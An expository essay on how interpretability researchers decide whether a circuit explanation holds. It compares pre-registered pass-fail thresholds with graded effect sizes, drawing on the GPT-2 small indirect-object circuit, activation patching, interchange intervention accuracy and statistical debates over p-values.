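# Pre-registered decision rules in interpretability research: pass-fail thresholds and graded effect sizes

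## How an interpretability experiment leads to a conclusion

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers change something inside a network, observe what happens to the output, and use many such interventions to explain which parts do which job. They have no agreed way to decide whether an explanation is right. Some write down before the experiment what they will measure and what number will count as success. Others think an explanation is usually right to a degree, so researchers should report an effect size with its uncertainty instead of a pass or a fail.

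In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and it is small by today's standards, with 117 million parameters. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, and has a simple solution, which is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) still use the task in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and count it among the most studied in the field.

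### From a sentence to a number

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), a later study of the same task, notes that this difference equals the log-odds between the two names. A difference of 0 therefore means no preference, and a difference of 4.0 means odds of about 55 to 1 for Mary. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or roughly 35 to 1, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. But its average probability for the correct name was only 49%, with most of the rest going to words that are neither name.

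Wang and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections claimed to produce the behaviour. Theirs has 26 of the 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The three main groups match the recipe. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-Inhibition Heads turn attention away from "John", and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. But the circuit also includes two Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues can only speculate that this helps the model hedge.

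To test a claim like this, a researcher has to interfere with the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about the repeated name. Ablation can still mislead. When they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over the same function.

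Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the network into another to see what changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. First comes a clean prompt, here the Mary and John sentence, during which the researcher saves the internal values. The second run uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information of interest, for instance the same sentence with three unrelated names. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, except that the researcher overwrites the component under study with its saved clean values. If the preference for "Mary" comes back, the component carried something the model needed. The amount that comes back is the recovery:

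recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, 0.0 in the corrupted run and 3.2 in the patched run. The corrupted run gives 0.0 because its prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so nothing in it favours either name. Recovery is then (3.2 − 0.0) / (4.0 − 0.0) = 0.80.

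Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. A component can be necessary without being sufficient. If the behaviour needs two components at once, restoring either one alone gives a recovery of 0.

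Patching scores a component, while a whole circuit is usually scored on faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour. A researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the behaviour that remains. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness with the same kind of ratio as recovery, with the circuit in place of the patched run, the intact network in place of the clean run, and a fully ablated network in place of the corrupted run. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the full model and the circuit. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, and they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. That percentage agrees with the ratio only if the fully ablated network scores exactly 0. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which formally tests published circuits, defines faithfulness as an average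 distance, so a lower score on its measure is better.

After obtaining the 87% result, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that the circuit and the full model should behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did behave alike when heads were removed at random or by group. But an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost the size of the original effect. A smaller, cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, which was better than that of their preferred circuit. Wang and colleagues wrote that their circuit improves on the cruder one but fails the most challenging tests. Their definitions call for "small" gaps and "similar" performance without giving a number for either.

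### The bar decides the headline

A researcher can report the recovery of 0.80 as a graded effect size: the component restores 80% of the preference for Mary, give or take some uncertainty. Or the researcher can apply a decision rule, a written rule that turns a measured result into a stated conclusion. If the rule compares the result with a fixed number, or threshold, the resulting pass or fail is a threshold verdict. For the same network, experiment and measurement, the component passes with a threshold of 0.75, and the researcher can write in the abstract that it accounts for the behaviour, but with a threshold of 0.90 it fails, and the researcher writes that the hypothesis did not hold up.

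Heimersheim and Nanda mention 90% of performance as a level one might look for in a circuit. They also consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10% of them. A threshold on recovery alone could therefore pass the less impressive circuit and fail the more impressive one.

### Choices that come before the number

The figure of 0.80 also depends on decisions that a reader of the headline never sees.

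The choice of inputs can change both the recovery score and which components the experiment identifies. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the second "John" for "Mary" instead of using unrelated names, so that the right answer becomes "John". The corrupted run might then score −4.0 instead of 0.0, and a patched run that still reached 3.2 would have a recovery of 7.2 / 8.0 = 0.90. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the subject, as in this swap, patching missed most of the three Name Mover Heads. When they corrupted the other two names, nearly every variant of the method found all three.

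An experiment can miss a component because of its metric. One of the Negative Name Mover Heads lowers the probability of the correct name, but in Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs that probability was already down to 0.03. It could hardly fall further, so the head's effect on probability looked like noise. The same head stood out when its effect was measured by logit difference.

The method of ablation or corruption can also affect the result. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of a word, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that this pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other, so the corruption had disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information.

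Researchers also have to choose a circuit size, and the choice is often arbitrary. Many methods rate every component for importance and keep those above a cut-off, so a lower cut-off gives a bigger circuit and, usually, a better faithfulness score. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and take the area under the resulting curve, so that comparisons between methods don't depend on a single cut-off.

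Finally, the researcher chooses how many prompts to use and what population to sample them from. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts in their IOI experiments. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formally defines a reported score as an average over a population of interventions, called the intervention distribution, and limits the claim to that population. Only the prompts vary if the researcher always patches the same set of heads, but if the researcher also samples heads, the method of sampling them becomes part of the claim.

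A specification is one complete set of such choices, and 0.80 is the result under one specification. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes of method often change a circuit's faithfulness substantially.

### How sure the number is

Even with every choice settled, a different batch of sentences would give a slightly different answer. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if one computed 95% intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value. The 95% describes the procedure over many uses, not the chance that one particular interval contains the true value. It also assumes that the whole statistical model is correct, including that nobody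 chose the analysis for its result.

Suppose the researcher computes recovery for each sentence, and the values average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.40. With 100 sentences, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. It excludes the 0.90 threshold but includes the 0.75 threshold, so the pass at 0.75 may be luck. With 500 sentences, the interval narrows to about 0.76 to 0.84, and the pass looks safe, but only for this specification, because adding sentences doesn't show what a different metric would have given.

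Power is the probability that a test detects an effect, or a failure, of a given size. Suppose the researcher will claim success only if the whole interval lies above 0.75, and the true recovery is 0.80. The researcher would then be able to claim success about 24% of the time with 100 sentences and about 80% of the time with 500. A failure with 100 sentences would therefore mostly reflect the small sample.

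The conclusion a result supports also depends on what the researcher was looking for. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps through the components to find out which are involved, from confirmatory patching, which checks whether a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. A sweep is bound to turn something up. In their IOI sweep, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as "detected" if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. If the effects of the 144 heads were only normally distributed noise, about six or seven heads would still meet that threshold, though the heads they detected all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. The usual remedy is to explore on some data and confirm on other data. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark does this with one set of sentences for finding circuits, another for tuning the method,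 and a private test set with names that appear nowhere in the public test and training data.

Exploratory analysis is not inferior to confirmatory analysis, and it is how Wang and colleagues found their circuit. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes the aim of preregistration as making clear which analyses are exploratory and which are confirmatory.

### Where pre-registration comes from

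Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, the design and the analysis, with a date, before the data exist. Medicine made it routine. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and *The ICMJE and URM* recounts that in September 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. An entry in a public registry had to state the hypothesis, the outcomes and the target number of subjects. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large US heart trials published before 2000 with later ones. A benefit on the main outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 earlier trials and 2 of the 25 later ones, all of which were registered. Twelve of those 25 had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which might once have been reported as the main result.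 Other things also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Psychologists also began to pre-register studies after Daryl Bem used methods much like those of other psychologists in experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, date some of the first pre-registered psychology studies to 2012, and the first registered reports at a psychology journal, *Cortex*, to 2013. In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the data exist. If they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, and reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan. A parapsychology journal had tried an early version of this format from 1976 to 1992.

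Wiseman and Watt cite one comparison in which 44% of pre-registered studies found a significant effect, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. But in the one earlier comparison limited to plain registry entries, where nobody reviewed the plan, about 68% of studies in both groups found a significant effect. Registering a plan may do little unless someone reviews it.

### Two separate questions

Whether researchers set a decision rule before seeing the data is separate from whether the rule gives a yes-or-no result. People tend to conflate them because they occur together in the familiar drug trial, where researchers fix a cut-off in advance and the result is either significant or not. Greenland and colleagues draw a related distinction between the significance cut-off, which is part of the study design, and the P value, a continuous quantity that nobody knows until the data are in.

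Both pass-fail and graded results occur with and without pre-registration. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, a graded result with no threshold fixed beforehand. Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule gives a yes or no for every head, and they don't report registering it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a preprint about shortcuts in the data used to grade automated explanations of network parts, includes both kinds of result with pre-registration. The team wrote decision rules for several follow-up experiments before running them. Some outcomes are verdicts, such as "leak replicates" for GPT-2 and "no position leak" for Google's model Gemma. For another follow-up, the recorded outcome is only "stated as measured". The registration is the team's own file, which they say they will release with their code, so for now readers can't check that the rules were written first.

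Medicine provides a stronger example of graded results reported under a plan fixed in advance. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* reports that the committee of editors that insisted on registration also tells authors to quantify their findings with confidence intervals and not to rely solely on hypothesis tests. The editors apparently saw no conflict between the two demands.

An IOI researcher could also pre-register a plan without a pass-fail threshold. The researcher might fix the 26 heads in advance, draw 500 new sentences with names that weren't used to find the circuit, replace every other head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names, and promise to publish the faithfulness ratio with its 95% interval, whatever the result. If the ratio is 0.65, the researcher can't quietly switch to a metric that gives 0.80. A threshold offers this protection only if it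 is set before the result is known, since anyone who has already seen 0.80 can choose 0.75 and pass. The graded plan doesn't settle whether 0.80 is good enough for a particular use, so a person who needs a yes or a no still needs a threshold.

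## The case for pass-fail thresholds fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher expects a component to account for most of GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" and measures a recovery of 0.71. If nobody has defined "most", the researcher can still adjust the analysis or the standard after seeing the result. A different metric might give 0.78, and so might leaving out a handful of odd sentences. Or the researcher could decide that 0.70 is a sensible standard. Each choice is defensible, and the researcher may sincerely believe the defence. Supporters of thresholds want researchers to write down the metric, the sentences and the standard before the experiment, so that 0.71 is clearly either a pass or a fail.

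### How flexibility produces false successes

The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn argued in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that researchers who choose among analyses without disclosing the choice can present almost anything as statistically significant.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a component has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. A researcher who runs twelve independent analyses avoids a false success in all of them with probability 0.95¹², or about 0.54. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

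1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Interpretability researchers can easily have twelve ways to run the same test, by combining three metrics, two ablation methods and two sets of prompts. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the twelve are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 46%. Analyses of the same network overlap, so the real chance is usually lower. It is still above 5%, and a reader who sees only the one success can't work out by how much.

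This problem gets worse when researchers screen many components at once, such as the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in statistics, suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for validating circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

A registered plan can list a single specification, which keeps the error rate at 5%. It can also list all twelve and make each test stricter. If each test has an error rate of about 0.42%, which is 5% divided by twelve, the chance of any false success stays just under 5%.

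A graded plan fixed in advance would also stop the researcher from swapping metrics, but a threshold limits how the result can be described as well. A researcher who has registered only the measurement can still call 0.71 "most" of the behaviour or "a substantial part" of it, whichever suits the paper. Wang and colleagues asked for "small" gaps, which left similar freedom in interpreting the result.

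### A test that the claim could have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. A pass is weak evidence when wrong circuits pass nearly as often as correct ones. Suppose a correct circuit passes a test 90% of the time, and a reader starts at even odds that the circuit is correct. After a pass, the reader should be only about 53% confident if a wrong circuit passes 80% of the time, but about 95% confident if a wrong circuit passes 5% of the time. This calculation uses starting odds, which Mayo's own account does not.

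Such tests occur in interpretability research. *poking and editing the circuits*, a write-up of experiments on one network, compares candidate subcircuits with the full network while pushing a node's value far outside its normal range. Most of the subcircuits passed this seemingly demanding test, and the write-up calls the result uninformative. The likely reason is that the network uses the tanh function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at the extremes. A large enough push puts all the subcircuits in the same flat region.

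The choice of data can also make failure impossible. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that controls the masculine form and claims that it detects doctors. But every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, so a neuron that detected men would behave identically. The claim would pass no matter how many such sentences the researcher tested. Only a sentence that separates the two ideas, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor, could refute it.

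Lee and colleagues build on a 2020 critique by Leavitt and Morcos, who objected that parts of the interpretability literature put building intuition ahead of stating falsifiable hypotheses. One of their targets was attention heatmaps, which may help a researcher think but don't commit anyone to a claim about the mechanism. Lee and colleagues consider causal and mechanistic work better in this respect, though they rate its hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. In their view, a claim useful for debugging a model needs a stable component, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. They think many current interpretations don't meet these requirements.

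A threshold supplies the pass-fail criteria, but it can't make the test severe, because a team can register one that almost any set of attention heads would meet.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor can't partly approve a medical system, so at some point they have to accept or reject an explanation of it. Advocates of thresholds want auditors to use the same standard for everyone.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes what happens without a pass-fail threshold fixed in advance. Two peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024), gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Wu et al. (2025) found that both were partly right but that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. Until then, someone deciding whether to rely on either explanation had no way to choose between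 them. Lan and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity keeps interpretability out of medicine, autonomous vehicles and finance.

As a remedy, they propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, guidelines developed from what works there, and a system that tracks which evidence each claim depends on. They ask that the guidelines stay minimal and open to revision, and they warn of "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist". So they support the demand for a way to decide, but don't propose a numerical threshold.

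The example also suggests that separate thresholds may not expose a conflict between explanations. If each team had registered its own threshold, both explanations might have passed, since both were partly right. The conflict would have come out sooner only if both teams had run the same test on the same inputs.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* turns these ideas into a three-stage procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The ICML website lists the work but doesn't name a track or workshop.

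Bugaud demonstrated the procedure on Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, as memory. Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, gives the rule that updates this memory:

new state = tanh(W × old state + u)

Here W is a table of learned weights, and u depends on the symbol the network has just read. The mechanism under test involves "input-invariant" dimensions, which are entries in the state that don't depend on the input.

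In the Predict stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers the exact criterion before generating the test data, and then tests the prediction blind on networks not used to develop it. Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses against registered thresholds and rejected 13. On 300 fresh networks, the blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Bugaud had also registered a cut-off for turning the score into a yes or a no, which favoured precision. At that cut-off, the prediction flagged 92.0% of all the positives, and 97.8% of the networks it flagged were true positives.

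The 13 rejections show that a hypothesis could fail the thresholds. Reporting them also lets readers see how many hypotheses Bugaud tried, which a paper about only the two survivors might have left out. If each threshold let a false hypothesis through 5% of the time, two or more of 15 false hypotheses would pass about 17% of the time, so the later stages matter.

In the Intervene stage, the researcher edits the network's weights or holds internal values fixed, compares the outcome with controls, and checks whether larger interventions have larger effects. This stage includes effect sizes, so the procedure isn't purely pass-fail. All 393 of Bugaud's edits to the proposed mechanism caused the expected break. If the trials were independent, this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%.

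The Validate stage freezes every setting and tests whether the claim holds outside the conditions in which the researcher developed it. Bugaud's claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. The framework also includes a power analysis for each stage to determine how many cases researchers need.

Bugaud proposes the procedure for any claim about a population of networks. That suits simple recurrent networks, which a researcher can train by the hundred. But the IOI circuit is a claim about a single network, GPT-2 small, and training 300 copies from scratch to test it would be very expensive. A researcher would have to test the claim on held-out prompts instead, and success would then be weaker evidence about other networks.

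### Six predictions about sign errors

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026) pre-registered pass-fail thresholds for five open language models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They studied sign errors in mathematics. In one example, Qwen calculates every product in a determinant correctly but writes a minus where it needs a plus, and answers 323 instead of 83. They wanted to know which layers produce the wrong sign, and whether finding those layers is enough to let a researcher change it.

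The team used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and set the thresholds, and held out another 2,253 for the test. Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they froze a plan for each model in git, a system that records dated versions of files, before computing any result on that model's held-out cases. Each frozen version contained the predictions, the thresholds, the held-out cases and the layers to test. The dates are the team's own records, kept in a public repository, and the work is a preprint.

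Most of the predictions concern the "lead", the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. The team predicted that the lead would peak late in the network, that the chosen layers would add to it, and that a single direction in the model's internal values would separate minus from plus. They also predicted what would happen when they removed that direction or interfered with correct answers. In a test they call steering, they subtracted the direction at full strength and counted how many wrong signs flipped. They predicted that almost none would flip for Phi.

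The table shows each threshold before the arrow and the held-out result after it. Where a threshold had several parts, the table lists only the main ones. In the first row, the first percentage in each pair is for determinants and the second is for integration by parts, a calculus task.

| Prediction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead peaks late | ≥60% of cases → 79.2% | ≥60% → 61.2% | ≥50%, ≥50% → 42.9%, 39.7% (near-miss) | ≥40%, ≥60% → 52.1%, 55.7% (near-miss) | ≥80%, ≥95% → 94.7%, 92.2% |
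| 2. Chosen layers add to the lead | both above 0 → 1.07, 1.72 | both above 0 → 0.47, 0.57 | both above 0 → 0.91, −0.35 (near-miss) | layer 37 above 0, layer 36 below → 0.89, −0.24 | both above 0 and above controls → 1.67, 1.16 |
| 3. One direction separates the signs | ≥70% of pairs → 80.1% | minus below plus → reversed (miss) | minus below plus → reversed (near-miss) | minus above plus → 0.67 against −0.47 | different test: removing chosen layers hurts more than removing controls → it did |
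| 4. Removal lowers the lead | lower at every dose → −0.44 to −1.72 | lower at every dose → −0.77, −1.61 | mean ≤ −1.5, ≥30% of cases beat random removal → −1.24, 26.2% (near-miss) | mean ≤ −0.30, ≥20% beat it → −0.32, 31.0% | little effect: mean ≥ −1.0, <50% beat it → −0.19, 4.7% |
| 5. Correct answers respond as planned | ≤5% broken → 0% | <3% broken → 0.8% | no bar | ≥40% broken → 73.8% | different test: ≤10% of errors flip → 0%, 2.7% |
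| 6. Steering flips errors | lead falls with dose → −7.15 (bar added later) | lead falls with dose → −8.14 | ≥5% flip → 27.3% | ≥20% flip → 57.5% | ≤10% flip → 4.1% |

Agarwal and colleagues count 23 of 29 predictions as confirmed, with five near-misses and one miss. The total excludes one of the pass-fail thresholds for Gemma, which they withdrew on the day they froze the Gemma plan, before taking any measurements. The 23 include the sixth prediction for Llama, which they added after the freeze and label exploratory. Without it, the score is 22 of 28.

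The most interesting successful prediction was that steering would flip fewer than 10% of Phi's errors. Phi's wrong signs appeared late in the network more consistently than any other model's, so someone who equated finding a mechanism with controlling it would have expected steering to work well. Steering flipped 6 of 145 errors, or 4.1%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 9%, which is entirely below the threshold. The team had set the threshold after studying other Phi cases, so the result shows that the pattern carries over to new problems in the same model.

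The Gemma case shows that keeping to a plan can mean reporting weaker results. According to the appendix, the team froze its choice of layers 55 and 58, but 58 and 60 then looked stronger on the held-out data. The team still scored the frozen pair and got four near-misses. Without a registered plan, it could have reported only the stronger pair. However, the main text contradicts the appendix by listing 58 and 60 as the frozen layers.

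Some passes are weaker evidence than others. Several thresholds require only an average above zero, which a layer with no consistent effect would meet about half the time. Qwen's 61.2% is 90 cases out of 147, and it would have failed with two fewer. The labels are also inconsistent. Gemma and Qwen both showed the reverse of the predicted order on the third prediction, but one was labeled a near-miss and the other a miss. Mistral and Phi both fell short on the calculus half of the first prediction, but Mistral got a near-miss while Phi got a pass, because Phi's plan based the decision on the pooled result.

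### Two predictions that failed

A pass-fail threshold fixed in advance can help a theory more when the theory fails it. One researcher, working with transformers of up to 13 million parameters, hypothesized that a network stores a fact in its internal values if and only if it needs the fact to predict what comes next. In May 2026 the researcher committed a prediction to a public git repository and then trained a network on paths through 100,000 small mazes. To predict the next step, the network needs the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell. A probe, a small model trained to read a fact from the network's internal values, should therefore have identified the starting cell hardly any better in the trained network than in an untrained one. The researcher had set the threshold for the difference in accuracy at 0.10 or less, but the difference was 0.15, so the prediction failed.

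The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow that attention might also copy parts of the input forward whether or not the network needs them. The next test used logs from a web server. Under the revised hypothesis, the size of the first request should have been present because the network could copy it. It was present, with a difference of 0.17. A running count of large responses should have been absent because the network didn't need it and would have had to compute it. But the difference was 0.29, and it was still 0.22 after the researcher adjusted for position in the session, a check devised after seeing the result.

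After the second failure, the researcher dropped the claim that usefulness for prediction decides what a network stores and kept only the part about copying. The researcher gave that part only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it.

Without the registered threshold of 0.10, the researcher could easily have described 0.15 as a faint trace and kept the original theory. In an earlier experiment on music, which had no registered threshold, the same researcher counted a difference of 0.09 as a weak confirmation.

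### The evidence isn't binary

Critics of thresholds can accept all of this and still object that evidence isn't binary just because someone has to make a decision. Recoveries of 0.74 and 0.76 are practically the same finding, but a bar of 0.75 fails the first and passes the second. A pass-fail verdict also leaves out the uncertainty. The 95% interval around Qwen's 61.2% runs from about 53% to 69%, so the data don't establish that the true figure is above the 60% bar. The appropriate bar also depends on how the result will be used. An engineer looking for a place to start debugging might be happy with a recovery of 0.60, while a hospital might want 0.95, and neither would learn much from a pass at 0.75.

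Supporters reply that people will apply a rule whether or not anyone writes it down. A reviewer who reads "0.71, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.79" still has to decide whether to recommend the paper, and an engineer still has to decide whether to ship the fix. If the rule is unwritten, they can set the threshold at 0.70 for a result they like and 0.80 for one they don't, and nobody can check.

I think that is a good reason for whoever makes the decision to write the rule down first.

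A researcher who has no decision to make has less reason to publish only a verdict. Agarwal and colleagues printed every measured value beside its threshold, so readers can see that Qwen passed narrowly and Llama comfortably. Some decision rules also allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", for an interval that crosses the threshold. Even when the value is printed, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out, readers can't tell from a single estimate whether researchers watched the results come in or steered the evaluation towards suspected failures while it ran.

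## The case for graded effect sizes

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, but it doesn't make the network follow an algorithm that a person could write down. A simple explanation of the network is therefore nearly always an approximation. GPT-2 small roughly follows the algorithm of dropping the repeated name, but its negative and backup heads don't fit that description. Supporters of graded effect sizes therefore think the scientific question is how closely an explanation fits the network and on which inputs it stops fitting, neither of which can be learned from a pass-fail result.

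### Being right to a degree

In the theory of causal abstraction, a researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and claims that each variable corresponds to particular parts of the network. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching parts.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with addition. Suppose the claim is that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that two features of its internal values store the carry. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1, and on 30 + 47, which has no carry, then repeats the first sum with the two features copied in from the second. In the algorithm, changing the carry from 1 to 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32. If the model also answers 32, the result supports the claim. This is an interchange intervention,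 which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the new output.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these tests in which the algorithm and the network agree:

IIA = interventions with matching outputs / all interventions tested

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% means that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, at least for the interventions tested. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls this unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks and uses a graded notion instead, in which an algorithm with an IIA of α is an approximate causal abstraction of the network "α-on-average". If α is 0.80, the algorithm correctly predicts the outcome of 80% of the interventions.

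A network can answer every input correctly and still score below 100% on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions in which its output matches the proposed algorithm's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interventions. The outputs differ in six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. The algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the network, but a pass-fail test for exactness would put it in the same class as an algorithm that failed all 32 interventions.

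The same thing happens with larger models. Mueller and colleagues tested whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stores the position of the correct option when it answers a multiple-choice question. With their strongest method, the best layer reached an IIA of 91% on simple questions about colours and 84% on school science questions. The carry variable in addition problems reached only 65%, which they call a faint sign of success. A 90% threshold would pass the first result and fail the other two, although 84% is close to the threshold and 65% may mean that the model has no carry variable at all.

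### What a cut-off discards

Suppose two independent teams measure the faithfulness of the same circuit with the same method, but on different samples of sentences. Both pre-registered a pass threshold of 0.90. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, so it would typically differ from the true value by about that much.

If two teams each pass independently with probability p, they reach opposite verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p).

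| True faithfulness | Chance that one team passes | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.94 | 98% | 4.4% |

When the true value is 0.90, the measurements of teams that reach opposite verdicts will differ by only about 0.03 on average. Readers who see only the verdicts would think the replication had failed, though they would say the results agreed if they saw both numbers.

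Larger samples make opposite verdicts less likely only if the true value differs from the threshold. With four times as many sentences, the standard error falls to 0.01, and the chance of opposite verdicts at a true value of 0.91 drops from 43% to 27%. At a true value of exactly 0.90, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many sentences the teams use.

Effect sizes are also easier to combine than pass-fail results. If one team reports 0.89 and the other 0.92, a reader can average them to get 0.905, with a standard error of about 0.014. A reader who has only a pass and a fail can't recover that estimate.

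If journals prefer passes, the bar also inflates the published numbers. Suppose a circuit's true faithfulness is 0.88. About 16% of teams would measure 0.90 or more by luck, and their estimates would average 0.91. Medicine seems to have this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform that has not been peer-reviewed, cites an analysis of 23,551 clinical trials. Among trials with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time. Registration can prevent this inflation if researchers publish the failures too, but it can't stop the two teams from contradicting each other.

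### What statisticians have said about bright lines

Statisticians have debated pass-fail thresholds for decades, mostly those applied to p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under a specified statistical model, usually one with no effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) was the first position the American Statistical Association took on a specific matter of statistical practice. It advises against basing scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It adds that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, because even a tiny effect produces a small p-value in a large enough sample. But it acknowledges that practical considerations often require a yes-or-no decision.

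Patra and Jha give the example of a reading app for schools. The app raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations in a trial with 100 pupils per group, and by 0.03 in another with 10,000 per group. Both trials have a p-value of 0.034, so both count as "significant", but their findings are nearly opposite for the school district, which had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 wouldn't justify the cost. The small trial's 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the gain may or may not be worthwhile, while the large trial's runs from 0.002 to 0.058, which rules out a worthwhile gain.

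McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, want to drop significance thresholds as the default in research and publishing. They would treat the p-value as one piece of evidence alongside earlier findings, the plausibility of the mechanism and the quality of the data. In their view, sorting results into two categories encourages people to think that the categories differ in kind. They cite experiments in which researchers from several fields, including statisticians, looked only at whether a p-value was above or below 0.05 and ignored the size of the effect.

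McShane and colleagues also repeat a warning that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result is often not itself significant. The same problem arises in comparing the two circuit teams, whose estimates of 0.89 and 0.92 differ by 0.03, which is about the standard error of that difference.

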